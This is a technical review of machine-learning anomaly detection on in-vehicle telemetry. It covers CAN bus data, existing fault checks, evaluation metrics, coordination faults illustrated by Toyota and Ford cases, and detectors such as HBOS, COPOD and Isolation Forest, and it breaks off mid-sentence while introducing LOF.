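# Machine-learning anomaly detection on in-vehicle telemetry: faults, latency, cost and evidence for safety use

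## Vehicle data streams and the fault checks already built into cars

In-vehicle telemetry is the time-stamped record of a vehicle's sensor readings, commands and internal controller states while it runs. Each signal, such as steering angle or wheel speed, forms one channel. Anomaly detection automatically searches these signals for abnormal behaviour. Manufacturers want to use it to find faults early and plan maintenance, and some also hope to use it for safety monitoring. A machine-learning detector learns normal behaviour from recordings of healthy driving, so it does not need an example of every fault. Vehicles already run many simpler checks, so the detector's value depends on the faults those checks miss.

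### From the accelerator pedal to a logged channel

The accelerator pedal is one source of vehicle data. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) describes the pedal of the Toyota Camry in unusual detail. The US road-safety regulator had asked NASA to study the Camry after drivers complained of cars speeding up by themselves. Two sensors convert the pedal's position into two voltages between 0 and 5 volts, both of which rise as the driver presses down. An electronic control unit (ECU), an embedded computer that runs one or more vehicle functions, converts the voltages into numbers 500 times a second. Its software uses these numbers to command the throttle, with no cable between the pedal and the engine.

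Sampling can create a false signal. When NASA fed electrical noise at about 500 Hz into both pedal lines on a bench simulator, the throttle position rippled at roughly 2 Hz, the difference between the noise frequency and the sampling rate. NASA found no source in the car strong enough to open the throttle this way.

Other ECUs receive some of the same values over the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, the shared wiring that Bosch developed in the mid-1980s. *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in In-Vehicle Networks* (Özdemir, İşyapar and colleagues, 2024) explains that every CAN message goes to every ECU on the bus, and only one message can travel at a time. A message carries an identifier and up to eight bytes of data. When two ECUs try to send at once, the message with the lower identifier goes first, so the less urgent message arrives a little late. The ECUs also send different messages at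 different rates. A logger records this traffic as time stamps and raw bytes. Converting the bytes into volts or kilometres per hour requires the manufacturer's decoding table, which differs between models and is usually secret.

Values recorded side by side in such a log therefore need not describe the same instant. For example, according to a 2015 Federal Register notice, Toyota's crash recorder takes vehicle speed, engine speed, brake-switch status and one pedal voltage from the CAN bus, and ECUs refresh these values either periodically or immediately.

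Most detectors nevertheless expect a table with one row per time step and one column per channel, which can be built in several ways. *Driver Profiling and Bayesian Workload Estimation Using Naturalistic Peripheral Detection Study Data* (2023) started from CAN signals recorded at about 200 Hz, filled the gaps by drawing straight lines between neighbouring samples, and then kept one row in ten, leaving 20 rows a second. Waiting for the next sample to draw each line was not a problem in a study of drivers' long-term workload, but it would delay a detector in a moving car. The *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) instead matched each frame of a 30-frames-per-second video to the CAN value with the closest time stamp.

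*Revitalizing Canonical Pre-Alignment for Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a third method, which merges the time stamps of all channels into one sorted list. Each channel gets a value wherever it has a sample and a placeholder, such as zero, everywhere else. A second table of ones and zeros, the mask, marks which entries are real. This preserves all the data, but the table can become very long when there are many channels.

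The mask is also useful when data go missing in blocks. *Towards Robust Real-World Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2025) lists temporary failures, communication losses and maintenance as causes, and notes that common models fill the gaps with zeros or the mean. Zero is a valid reading for speed or brake pressure, so without a mask a detector cannot tell a stationary car from a sensor that has stopped sending data.

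Fleet data are much coarser. In *Anomaly Detection for Early Failure Identification on Automotive Field Data*, Jain and Tarey (2023) received 45 parameters once a second from electric off-road load carriers and reduced them to means and standard deviations over 30 seconds. These summaries suit a slowly wearing hydraulic pump, but a half-second dropout would barely change the 30-second mean.

### The checks that cars already run

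The simplest check compares a reading with fixed limits. The Camry's engine ECU has separate fault codes for a pedal voltage that is too low, too high or erratic. A rate limit applies to the change between successive readings. Özdemir and colleagues point out that two successive speed values can each be possible for the car while the change between them exceeds any acceleration it could manage. Redundant sensors allow a further check. The Camry has two on the pedal and two on the throttle valve, and a plausibility rule tests whether each pair agrees.

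Other checks protect the messages between ECUs. AUTOSAR is a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises ECU software. Its *E2E Protocol Specification* has the sender add a counter, a data identifier and a checksum to each message. The counter goes up by one with each message, so a repeated count means the receiver has no new data. A small jump is tolerable, but a larger one means that too many messages were lost. A wrong identifier points to a message meant for another receiver, and a wrong checksum points to flipped bits. If nothing new arrives in time, the receiver declares a timeout. AUTOSAR warns that lost or delayed messages may go undetected if the check does not run periodically. The check also doesn't test whether the data was correct before it was sent, so if a sensor reports a wrong voltage, the ECU will send it with a valid counter and checksum.

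A watchdog is a timer that the software must reset on schedule. If the software hangs, the timer runs out and restarts the processor. The Camry's engine ECU has two processors that also monitor each other through a regular "heartbeat" signal, and a reset of either one disables the throttle motor.

When a check fails, the ECU can store a diagnostic trouble code, a short label for the fault that a workshop reads through the on-board diagnostics (OBD) port. Some codes also light a warning lamp or put the car into a "limp-home" mode with reduced engine power. *Anomaly Detection for Vehicle Diagnostics Based on OBD Snapshots With Cause Investigation* (Vučinić, Seidel and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of OBD. The system applies threshold rules to a finite list of faults, mainly in propulsion and emission control. The standard defines more than 250 signals, but a modern car supports only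 around 50. One problem often triggers several codes, and only a handful of signal values are stored to help find the cause. Much of this design comes from emissions law. NASA observed that the codes the US government requires serve emission control and need not cover safety-critical failures.

### One rule and the faults it misses

The Camry's pedal rule shows both the strength and the limit of such checks. Call the two pedal voltages V1 and V2. In a healthy pedal V2 sits 0.8 volts above V1, and the ECU accepts a deviation of 0.4 volts either way:

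0.4 V ≤ V2 − V1 ≤ 1.2 V

With the pedal released, V1 is about 0.8 volts and V2 is about 1.6. If the V2 wire touches the 5-volt supply, the difference jumps to 4.2 volts and the ECU sets a code. If the two wires touch each other, the difference drops to zero and the ECU also sets a code. NASA estimated that about 86% of all possible voltage pairs would trigger a code.

If both voltages rise together, to 3.0 and 3.8 volts, the difference is still 0.8 volts and both readings are within range. At 3.0 volts on V1, the ECU opens the throttle fully, even if the driver's foot is off the pedal. NASA showed that suitable resistances between the two signal wires and the supply could put the voltages in the accepted band without setting a fault code. Both faults had to appear within half a second of each other, with resistances in narrow ranges. A further safeguard cuts fuel when the engine runs fast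 with the pedal released, but it does not act here because the pedal reads as pressed.

The two faults can also occur at different times. In the later Camry pedals, a leak between the signal wires could stay within the accepted band as long as its resistance exceeded 130 or 170 ohms, depending on the supplier. The car would then drive normally and set no code until a second fault occurred on the V2 wire. The team found such a leak in a failed pedal of an earlier design, where a hair-thin tin crystal connected the two signals with a resistance of 248 ohms. When they reproduced that short in a 2005 Camry, the car set a code if the short appeared during driving, but not if it appeared while the car was off and the driver then started it with the pedal partly pressed.

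The ECU keeps relearning the pedal's released position to allow for differences between sensors, which creates another gap in the fault checks. If the supply voltage to both sensors sags, the ECU can adopt the lower readings as the new zero. When the voltage recovers, the ECU treats the rise as a pedal press and can open the throttle by up to 10 degrees.

None of this explains the complaints that started the investigation. The U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NASA had found no evidence of an electronic malfunction behind large unintended accelerations, and data from 188 complaint vehicles gave no proof that the second fault was occurring. The case shows how a sound rule can fail but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

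More rules would help. For example, one could flag a full-throttle pedal reading during hard braking, whatever the value of V2 − V1. But someone has to think of each rule and set limits that hold in every driving condition, and even 19 channels form 171 pairs. The hardest cases are coordination faults, in which every channel stays within its normal range but the relationship between channels is abnormal.

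### Learning from fault-free driving

A learned detector replaces the hand-written limits with a model fitted to nominal data, meaning recordings that engineers assume are free of faults. This approach is called one-class learning because the training data contain only the normal class. The terminology is inconsistent across papers. Özdemir and colleagues call training on normal data alone "semi-supervised", while Jain and Tarey call their one-class method "unsupervised".

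The procedure starts with scaling, so that engine speed in thousands does not swamp a pedal voltage. *STREAM-VAE* (2025), which describes a neural-network detector for vehicle telemetry, takes the mean and spread of each channel from nominal training data only; faulty values would otherwise distort the scale. The software then cuts the recording into windows, each a fixed number of consecutive time steps that the detector scores together. The stride is the number of steps from the start of one window to the start of the next. A recording of T steps, with windows of w steps and a stride of k, gives

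N = ⌊(T − w) / k⌋ + 1

windows, where the brackets mean rounding down. At stride 1 this becomes T − w + 1, the count that Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler (2026), in *ECoLAD*, use for their speed measurements at Mercedes-Benz. *STREAM-VAE* trains at stride 10 with 90% overlap, which implies windows of 100 steps, and evaluates at stride 1. For a recording of 40,000 steps, that makes 3,991 windows for training but 39,901 for evaluation.

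For each window, the fitted model computes an anomaly score, which is higher the less the window resembles nominal data. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, and choosing that threshold is a separate problem. In live use, the score belongs to the last time step in the window, as *Surprised by Attention* (2026) states for its vehicle detector. Offline benchmarks sometimes assign it to the middle of the window instead, which aligns the score better with the labelled fault but uses samples recorded after that point, which a moving car would not yet have.

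An anomaly detector trained on nominal data depends on that data coming from healthy vehicles. Jain and Tarey had a year of data from more than 40 vehicles. They kept the data from vehicles without trouble codes, compared those vehicles with one another, and used each vehicle for either training or testing, but not both. They also found that the hydraulics behaved so differently with and without a load that each condition needed its own model. Removing vehicles with trouble codes is sensible, but faults that the existing rules miss remain in the data, and the detector learns them as normal. For example, a Camry with an electrical leak between its pedal wires that set no trouble code would be counted as healthy.

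There are too few examples of each fault to train an ordinary classifier. The vehicle recording in *Surprised by Attention* has 80,000 time steps but only 30 labelled anomalies, spread over six types such as flatlines, drifts and broken correlations. The earliest comes at step 43,410, so the first half of the recording, which is used for training, contains none. Public data help little. Özdemir and colleagues found that CAN datasets mostly serve research on attacks or driver behaviour, and that data on faults are lacking. Even a large collection would cover only faults that somebody had already recognised, and Jain and Tarey note that many problems are missed in design-stage analysis and have no fault code. Researchers therefore often make their own test faults, as *STREAM-VAE* does by adding synthetic anomalies to clean test drives, but the value of such a test depends on how closely the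 synthetic faults resemble real ones.

Fault detection looks for parts, wiring and software that fail by accident, while intrusion detection looks for messages that an attacker has forged, altered or suppressed. Both use CAN bus data and many of the same methods, but an attacker, unlike a broken sensor, can adapt to the detector.

### Counting hits and false alarms

Take an invented test of 10,000 windows, of which 200 contain a fault. The table shows what one detector might do at three thresholds.

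| Threshold | Fault, alarm (TP) | Fault, no alarm (FN) | No fault, alarm (FP) | No fault, no alarm (TN) | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 100 | 20 | 9,780 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Middle | 150 | 50 | 196 | 9,604 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Low | 180 | 20 | 980 | 8,820 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of faulty windows that raise an alarm, TP / (TP + FN). Many papers combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.55 at the middle threshold. Accuracy, the share of all windows judged correctly, is useless here because a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 98%, compared with 97.5% for this detector at the middle threshold.

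The false-positive rate is the share of fault-free windows that raise an alarm, FP / (FP + TN). It is easily confused with the share of alarms that are false. Özdemir and colleagues give the correct formula but describe it as the share of positive predictions that were wrong. At the middle threshold, the false-positive rate is 2%, but 57% of the alarms are false. A driver would instead notice the number of false alarms per hour. With one window a second, and each false positive counted as its own alarm, a 2% false-positive rate produces about 70 false alarms an hour.

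Two further measures cover all thresholds at once. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate. The area under it, AUC-ROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty window scores higher than a randomly chosen fault-free one, so random scoring gives an AUC-ROC of 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is AUC-PR. Rough estimates from the table's three rows are about 0.93 for AUC-ROC and 0.55 for AUC-PR. The detector looks much better on AUC-ROC because the false-positive rate divides the false alarms by a very large number of fault-free windows.

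AUC-PR also depends on how common faults are in the test. If only 20 of the 10,000 windows were faulty, precision at the middle threshold could fall from 43% to 7% with no change in recall, false-positive rate or position on the ROC curve. Random scoring gives an AUC-PR about equal to the share of anomalous points, which is 0.022 in the vehicle recording of Özer and colleagues. A result of 0.06 is therefore well above chance on that recording, but would be below chance in a test where a tenth of the points were anomalous.

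## What faults look like in the data, and how coordination between signals is lost

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail, an error is a gap between a measured or computed value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of the intended behaviour (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*). For example, a corroded connector is a fault, the wrong voltage it produces is an error, and a gearbox that changes down by itself is a failure. Telemetry contains only values, and the correct values are usually unknown, so a detector has to infer an error from how a channel changes or how well it fits the other channels.

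### Six patterns

*STREAM-VAE* and *Surprised by Attention*, both by researchers at Mercedes-Benz and Esslingen, sort anomalies into the same six types. *STREAM-VAE* attributes brief transients to driver input or electrical disturbances, and slow drifts to load or temperature. The other causes in the table are ordinary engineering examples.

| Pattern | What the channel does | A possible cause | Channels it touches |
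|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | Jumps and returns within a few samples | A brief current surge | Battery current |
| Drift | Moves slowly away from the correct value | A sensor that warms up | Yaw rate, pressure |
| Level shift | Steps to a new offset and stays there | A steering-angle sensor that a workshop refitted off-centre | Steering angle |
| Variance jump | Keeps its average but scatters more | A damaged tooth on the ring that a wheel-speed sensor reads | One wheel speed |
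| Flatline | Repeats one value | An ECU that keeps sending the last reading of a dead sensor | Vehicle speed |
| Correlation break | Moves plausibly, but out of step with a related channel | A slipping clutch | Engine speed and wheel speed |

*STREAM-VAE* injected these patterns into one or more correlated channels and kept the altered values within each channel's valid range, so a fixed limit would miss them. The recording used in *Surprised by Attention* has 30 labelled anomalies, which last 1 to 292 time steps (median 108) and affect one to four of the 19 channels (median two).

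Those durations matter because the detector works on windows of 100 steps. A level shift lasting 108 steps appears as a jump only in windows that contain its start or end. In a window wholly inside the shift, the channel looks like ordinary driving with a different average. If that average is also normal, the detector can find the fault only by comparing the channel with others.

A more general scheme sorts anomalies by their extent in time. *EngineAD* (Hojjati, Roth and colleagues, 2026) gives vehicle examples of the three classes: a sudden pressure spike (point anomaly), an unusual braking sequence (contextual anomaly) and an irregular engine vibration (sequence anomaly). A one-sample spike is a point anomaly, while drifts, level shifts, variance jumps and flatlines are normally sequence anomalies. Any of these can also be contextual, since a speed channel that stays at zero is normal in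 a car park but anomalous on a motorway.

Correlation breaks fit this scheme badly because each channel may look normal against its own history. Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore add a class of channel-correlation anomalies in *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection*. These anomalies disturb the joint distribution of the channels without necessarily producing an extreme value in any of them.

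### When the channels no longer agree

The correlation break is the obvious coordination fault, but other patterns can also disrupt the relation between channels that all stay in range. For example, if the speed channel freezes at 20 m/s while the driver brakes, the result is a flatline at an ordinary value. That value is abnormal only because it disagrees with the wheel speeds and the brake signal.

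*Surprised by Attention* gives the example of a steering command that no longer produces the expected lateral response. Simple mechanics predicts how large that response should be. The bicycle model treats the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another. In a steady turn it gives

a = v²δ / (L + Kv²)

where a is the lateral acceleration, v the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels on the road and L the wheelbase. K is the understeer gradient, the extra steering angle that the car needs for each unit of lateral acceleration. A neutral-steering car has K = 0. At 20 m/s, with a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a wheel angle of 0.02 radians (just over one degree), the expected lateral acceleration is

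a = 400 × 0.02 / 2.8 ≈ 2.9 m/s²

Suppose the accelerometer reads 0.3 m/s². That value is in range, because the same car would produce it at the same speed on a gentle bend with a radius of about 1,300 m. The speed and steering angle are ordinary too. But the residual, the measured value minus the expected one, is −2.6 m/s², so the three readings are inconsistent with each other. Either the accelerometer is faulty or the car really isn't turning, and other channels are needed to tell which.

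The model also shows how much the signals can disagree in a healthy car. With a plausible K of 0.003 rad per m/s², the expected acceleration falls from 2.9 to 2.0 m/s², so a detector that assumed neutral steering would find a residual of −0.9 m/s² in a car with no fault. A road that slopes sideways by 3% changes the accelerometer reading by another 0.3 m/s². When the driver turns the wheel quickly, the car's response also takes a few tenths of a second to build up, which the steady-state formula ignores. A residual of −2.6 m/s² can still be distinguished from these effects, but an accelerometer that reads 10% low probably can't.

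The paper's other example is throttle position no longer moving with engine torque. A leaking turbocharger hose could cause this, since the throttle opens as usual but less air reaches the cylinders. But most production cars have no engine torque sensor, so the "torque" channel is an estimate that the engine ECU computes from quantities such as air flow and ignition timing. If the fault affects something that calculation leaves out, throttle and estimated torque will still move together, and the mismatch will appear between estimated torque and the car's acceleration.

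Wheel-speed faults are easier to spot because four channels measure nearly the same thing, though they should not agree exactly. In the steering example's turn, which has a radius of 140 m, the outer wheels must turn about 1.1% faster than the inner wheels if the two sides are 1.6 m apart. A sensor that reads 5% low is still well within range, but such a turn cannot explain the gap. Small gaps are normal even between wheels on the same side of the car. In the *STREAM-VAE* recording, the average speeds of the front-left and rear-left wheels differ by about 0.6%.

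For most pairs of channels there is no convenient formula, and the relation has to come from data. Take two channels, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation ρ of 0.95. The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far a pair of readings (x, y) lies from the centre, given how the channels usually move together:

D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

For the readings (1.5, 1.5), D² is 0.225 / 0.0975, so D is about 1.5. For (1.5, −1.5), D² is 8.775 / 0.0975, so D is about 9.5. In both cases, each channel is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, which is unremarkable. If the data follow a normal distribution, about a third of healthy readings have a larger D than (1.5, 1.5), while practically none have a D as large as that of (1.5, −1.5).

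This contrast depends on how tightly the two channels are linked. With a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.95, the distance of (1.5, −1.5) shrinks from 9.5 to 3.0, and about one healthy reading in 90 would lie further out. The relation between steering and lateral acceleration changes with speed. In the neutral-steering car, the wheel angle that produces 2.9 m/s² at 20 m/s produces only 0.18 m/s² at 5 m/s. The two are linked quite tightly at any one speed, but a single correlation over all speeds would be weaker, so a useful detector has to take speed into account.

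The scoring rule also affects which faults are detected. Zhong and colleagues describe channel-correlation anomalies as events in which individual variables can look normal, but their formula counts the total score only if every channel's score exceeds that channel's threshold. With ordinary single-channel scores and a threshold of three standard deviations, the readings (1.5, −1.5) would not qualify. The formula suits simultaneous disturbances in several channels but would miss the coordination faults described here.

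### Healthy changes that look like faults

Relations between channels also change for reasons unrelated to defects. *STREAM-VAE* lists gear changes, sudden load steps and the transition from urban to highway driving as common examples, and notes that links between vehicle subsystems often depend on context.

During an automatic gear change, the engine ECU may cut torque for a few tenths of a second while the driver holds the accelerator pedal still. Torque briefly stops following pedal position, and the ratio of engine speed to wheel speed changes to a new value. In an electric car, the motor can do the braking, so the friction brakes produce no torque even though the driver is pressing the brake pedal. Both events are frequent, and a detector can learn them if the nominal data contain enough examples.

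Towing changes the relationship between drive force and acceleration for longer. A drive force of 3,000 newtons accelerates an 1,800 kg car at about 1.7 m/s², but only at 1.0 m/s² with a 1,200 kg trailer. A dragging brake or a steep hill would reduce acceleration similarly. A signal from the trailer socket or a slope estimate would help distinguish these causes, if the log contains one.

Tyres wear down over months. If a tyre with a radius of 320 mm loses 3 mm of tread, its wheel turns about 0.9% faster at the same road speed. If one tyre on an axle is new and the other is this worn, the wheel speeds on a straight road would look like those in a gentle bend. Low tyre pressure has a similar effect, and some tyre-pressure warnings rely on it. The same small difference can come from harmless wear or from a fault that the driver should fix.

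Ice is the hardest case because it can look almost exactly like the steering fault in the data. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, the tyres cannot produce more than about 1 m/s² of lateral acceleration, whatever the steering angle. The car in the earlier example would fall at least 1.9 m/s² short of the expected value even with every part working. Possenti and colleagues explain, for cameras, lidar and radar, that environmental interference is not a fault in the strict ISO 26262 sense. It falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when a system without a defect reaches the limits of its performance. A driver may still want a warning on ice, but replacing the accelerometer would be unnecessary.

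Adding winter drives to the nominal data reduces false alarms, but it can also make the detector miss sensor faults. If those data contain many cars sliding on ice and no channel that indicates grip, the detector learns that a wheel angle of 0.02 radians with little lateral acceleration is normal. It will then also treat that combination as normal when a broken sensor produces it on a dry road.

### Are coordination faults typical?

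*Surprised by Attention* states that faults in vehicle telemetry rarely push single channels out of range and that "the typical failure mode is a *coordination break*". Its conclusion calls such breaks the dominant fault mode in the Mercedes-Benz recording. If this is true, most of the checks now in cars are designed for the wrong kind of fault. But the paper cites no field data for the claim and doesn't count its 30 anomalies by type. If they were split evenly over the six types, only five would be correlation breaks.

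The paper finds that its detector, AxonAD, which was designed to detect such breaks, outperforms the others by a wide margin, and calls this consistent with the breaks being common. That is weak support, because a detector can outperform others for many reasons. The claim also depends on what counts as a coordination break. If the term covers every in-range flatline or drift that makes one channel inconsistent with another, most of the anomalies may well qualify, but then the claim means little more than that the faults were in range.

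*EngineAD*, by Hojjati and colleagues, provides independent data from 13 engine sensors on 25 trucks of the same model, recorded over six months. Technicians used the sensor traces and maintenance reports to mark periods that might precede an engine failure. The researchers trained nine detectors on each truck's normal data. A histogram method that scores each input separately averaged an F1 score of 0.64 across the fleet, and none of the others, including several that consider inputs jointly, averaged more than 0.65. If most of these faults mainly broke the relations between signals, the joint methods would probably have a clear lead.

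The way the team prepared the data weakens this comparison. To protect the owner's information, it replaced the 13 sensor channels with eight principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the sensors. These were the fewest components that explained 95% of the variance. Even the histogram method therefore worked on combinations of sensors. More seriously, the team discarded the components with the least variance, which are the ones that reveal a break between two tightly linked sensors. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, the first component carries 97.5% of the variance, so the 95% rule would drop the second. The reading (1.5, −1.5) would then fall exactly at the centre of the healthy data.

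The data also cover only engines, and the labels distinguish normal from abnormal without naming a type of fault. The data neither confirm nor refute the Mercedes-Benz claim. How common coordination faults are in ordinary vehicles is unknown, but recall files show that they occur and that some are dangerous.

### Two gearbox faults in Ford pickups

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V237*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, concerns Ford F-150 pickups from model years 2015 to 2017 with a six-speed automatic gearbox. NHTSA sent owners' complaints about unintended downshifts to Ford on October 30, 2024, and a Ford review group began investigating the next day. NHTSA opened its own investigation in March 2025, according to the CarComplaints article *Ford F-150 Transmission Downshift Recall Affects 1,537,000 Trucks*. The recall followed in 2026 and covers 1,392,935 vehicles, according to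 Motor1's *Ford Recalls 1.4 Million Trucks For Faulty Transmissions*.

The fault starts in the lead frame, a part that carries electrical connections inside the gearbox. Heat cycles and vibration degrade those connections over time. The powertrain controller then briefly reads a wrong position from the transmission range sensor, and the gearbox can drop from sixth gear to second. This sensor reports whether the gearbox is in park, reverse, neutral or drive. With this gearbox's ratios of 0.69 and 2.34, an engine turning at 1,800 rpm would have to speed up to about 6,100 rpm to match the road speed, and it slows the rear wheels until it does. NTD's *Ford Recalls 1.4 Million F-150 Trucks for Sudden Downshift, Crash Risk* quotes the recall report, which warns of "an abrupt wheel speed reduction for a short duration" and of sliding rear tyres. The Truth About Cars' *Ford Recalling 1.4 Million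 F-150 Pickups Due to Transmission Issue* reports that 43% of the owners investigators interviewed said the rear wheels had locked up at least once. Ford knew of two injuries and one accident that might be related.

A log with the right channels would have shown several signals disagreeing. The range signal would briefly leave "drive" at highway speed, and the gearbox would shift down four gears although the driver had neither floored the accelerator nor asked for a lower gear. Engine speed would jump, and the rear wheels would turn more slowly than the front ones. Each of these values can also occur in normal driving. Because a hard press on the accelerator also causes a downshift, the pedal channel is essential for distinguishing a faulty downshift from one caused by the driver's pedal.

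By the time the wheel speeds disagree, though, the truck is already skidding. An early warning would have to come from brief, harmless errors in the range signal, which a fleet log with one sample a second could easily miss. The existing diagnostics did catch some cases. NTD reports that a warning light may come on, and Consumer Reports that dealers will update the controller's software on every truck but replace the lead frame only if the truck had already stored certain trouble codes.

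Older F-150s, from model years 2011 to 2014, had a related defect that caused signal loss from a different sensor, the output shaft speed sensor, which measures how fast the shaft leaving the gearbox turns. Ford attributed the defect to production problems at the lead-frame supplier, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *Ford Recalls 1.4 million F-150 Trucks Due to Gear Shift Issue*. Ford issued four recalls for it between 2016 and 2024. Losing this signal can cause an unintended shift into first gear, according to *福特在美召回近4.5万辆F-150*, a report by the Chinese news outlet TMTPost on a recall of 44,963 trucks from model year 2014.

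The output shaft drives the wheels through fixed gears, so its speed should equal the speed of the driven wheels times the axle ratio. At 30 m/s, with tyres of 0.4 m radius and an axle ratio of 3.55, the shaft turns at about 2,500 rpm. If the lost signal is logged as zero, that value is impossible while the wheels are turning at motorway speed, although it would be normal in a parked truck. A learned detector could learn this relation from ordinary driving, but an engineer who anticipated the fault could also check it with a single hand-written rule.

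## Detectors that learn normal values and normal sequences

A learned detector's scoring formula determines which faults can raise its anomaly score. Some popular formulas depend only on how common each value is by itself, so they cannot detect an unusual combination of two common values.

The two channels from the Mahalanobis example, which have a correlation of 0.95, provide a simple check of whether a detector can register coordination faults. The individual values in (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are equally common, but healthy data contain only combinations like (1.5, 1.5), so the detector should give (1.5, −1.5) a clearly higher score.

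### Scoring each channel separately

HBOS, the histogram-based outlier score, is among the simplest detectors in use. Goldstein and Dengel (2012), in *Histogram-based Outlier Score (HBOS)*, build a histogram of the training values for each channel and scale it so that the tallest bar has height 1. A new reading falls into one bar per channel, and its score is

HBOS = Σ log(1 / hⱼ)

where hⱼ is the height of the bar in channel j and the sum runs over all channels. Rare values fall into low bars and add a lot to the score.

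Bars of equal width work badly when a channel has a long tail, because most readings crowd into a few bars. Brake torque in the *STREAM-VAE* recording, for example, has a mean of 190 and a standard deviation of 658. Goldstein and Dengel therefore recommend putting the same number of training values into each bar, which makes the bars wide and low where values are sparse. A common rule of thumb sets the number of bars to the square root of the number of rows, which gives 200 bars for 40,000 rows.

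In the two-channel example, the bars at 1.5 and −1.5 are both about a third as tall as the tallest bar, and each adds 1.125 to the score. Both readings score 2.25, so HBOS cannot distinguish them. Goldstein and Dengel acknowledge that the method cannot model dependencies between features, and *Extended Histogram-based Outlier Score (EHBOS)* (2025) also describes it as limited in capturing interactions. A two-dimensional histogram for each pair of channels would help, because (1.5, −1.5) would fall into an empty cell. But 19 channels would need 171 of these histograms, each with many more cells to fill than a single-channel histogram.

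COPOD (copula-based outlier detection) treats channels as independent, although a copula is a function that describes how variables depend on each other, separately from how each one is distributed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *COPOD*, start with the share of training rows in which every channel is at or below its value in the new reading. This joint share depends on how the channels move together, but it shrinks towards zero as channels are added, so the team works with logarithms. In deriving the logarithmic form, they replace the joint share with the product of the separate shares for each channel, which is valid only if the channels are independent.

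The score that the algorithm actually computes is the largest of three sums:

COPOD = max(L, R, S)

L = −Σ log uⱼ, where uⱼ is the share of training values in channel j at or below the reading

R = −Σ log vⱼ, where vⱼ is the share at or above it

S uses −log uⱼ for channels with a long lower tail and −log vⱼ for the others. Each term involves only one channel, so S does not depend on the copula.

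For the healthy pair (1.5, 1.5), about 6.7% of the training values in each channel are at least as high, so R is 2 × 2.7 = 5.4. For the broken pair (1.5, −1.5), L and R each combine one rare tail with one common one, which gives 2.8. S reaches 5.4 only if the first channel has its long tail at the top and the second has its long tail at the bottom. The broken pair never scores higher than the healthy one, and usually scores about half as much.

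Keeping the true joint share would not have solved this, because the broken pair would still look less extreme. About 5% of healthy readings have both channels at 1.5 or above, while about 7% have the first at 1.5 or above and the second at −1.5 or above. A detector would have to check for a high first channel combined with a low second one, which almost never occurs in healthy data. With many channels, there are too many such combinations to check them all.

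Two years later, the same researchers published a nearly identical score and stated the independence assumption openly. *ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports an average AUC-ROC of 0.824 on 30 benchmark datasets, the same to three digits as one reported for COPOD. The paper also shows that the method struggles when anomalies lie in no channel's tail and mingle with normal points, as in the Ionosphere dataset. ECOD reaches an AUC-ROC of 0.83 there, against 0.93 for a detector that measures distances to nearby points. A coordination fault in which every channel stays in range poses the same difficulty.

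### Scoring the channels jointly

Isolation Forest uses random cuts. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, describe the standard procedure. It draws a small random sample of training rows, picks a channel at random, picks a random value between that channel's minimum and maximum, and divides the rows at that value. It repeats this on each part until every row is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Many such trees form the forest. A new reading passes through each tree, and the score depends on how many cuts it takes to isolate it:

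s = 2^(−E(h) / c(n))

E(h) is the average number of cuts over all trees, n is the number of rows used for each tree, and c(n) is a normalising constant, about 10.2 for 256 rows. A reading that takes 4 cuts on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44.

Each cut uses only one channel, but successive cuts can combine two. Suppose the first cut keeps rows in which channel one is above 0.5, and the next keeps those in which channel two is below 0. Almost no healthy row meets both conditions, so (1.5, −1.5) is soon isolated. Isolation Forest can therefore detect a coordination fault if the same path through a tree cuts both channels. This happens often with two channels, but with 19 channels and the usual limit of eight cuts for 256 rows, only about one full-length path in nine cuts both channels of a given pair.

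Cuts parallel to the axes also create what Hariri and colleagues call "ghost" clusters. They generated two clusters of points, around (0, 10) and (10, 0), and the forest also gave low anomaly scores near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there were no data. In a log where drivers press either the accelerator or the brake, a reading with both pedals pressed would sit in a ghost cluster, and the forest could score it as normal.

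Their remedy is to cut at random slopes, so that one cut can involve several channels. *Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) points out that these slanted cuts are still straight, and so unsuitable for data that need curved boundaries. The relation between speed, steering angle and lateral acceleration is curved.

Hofmockel and Sax (2018), in *Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection in Raw Vehicle Sensor Data*, tested the standard Isolation Forest on Audi's vehicle data. They wanted cars to transmit only unusual data, to save on transmission costs. Across nine tests, they trained on 22 to 71 hours of fleet driving, with 31 to 353 signals sampled ten times a second. Isolation Forest averaged an AUC-ROC of 0.908, against 0.878 for a small reconstruction network. The forest separated accidents from normal driving almost perfectly. It tended to miss hard braking and speeding, but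 flagged someone opening the rear left window, because that was rare in the training data. In one test of stability-control interventions, with 353 signals, its AUC-ROC was 0.53, barely above chance.

Accidents produce extreme accelerations, so detecting them is little evidence that a detector can find coordination faults. The window example also shows that a rare event need not be a fault. Hofmockel and Sax scored each time step separately and proposed features that describe changes over time as future work.

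The Local Outlier Factor, or LOF, measures distances in the space of all channels. Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000), in *LOF*, proposed giving every point a degree of being an outlier instead of a yes-or-no label. The calculation has three stages. For a reading p and one of its k nearest neighbours o, the reachability distance is

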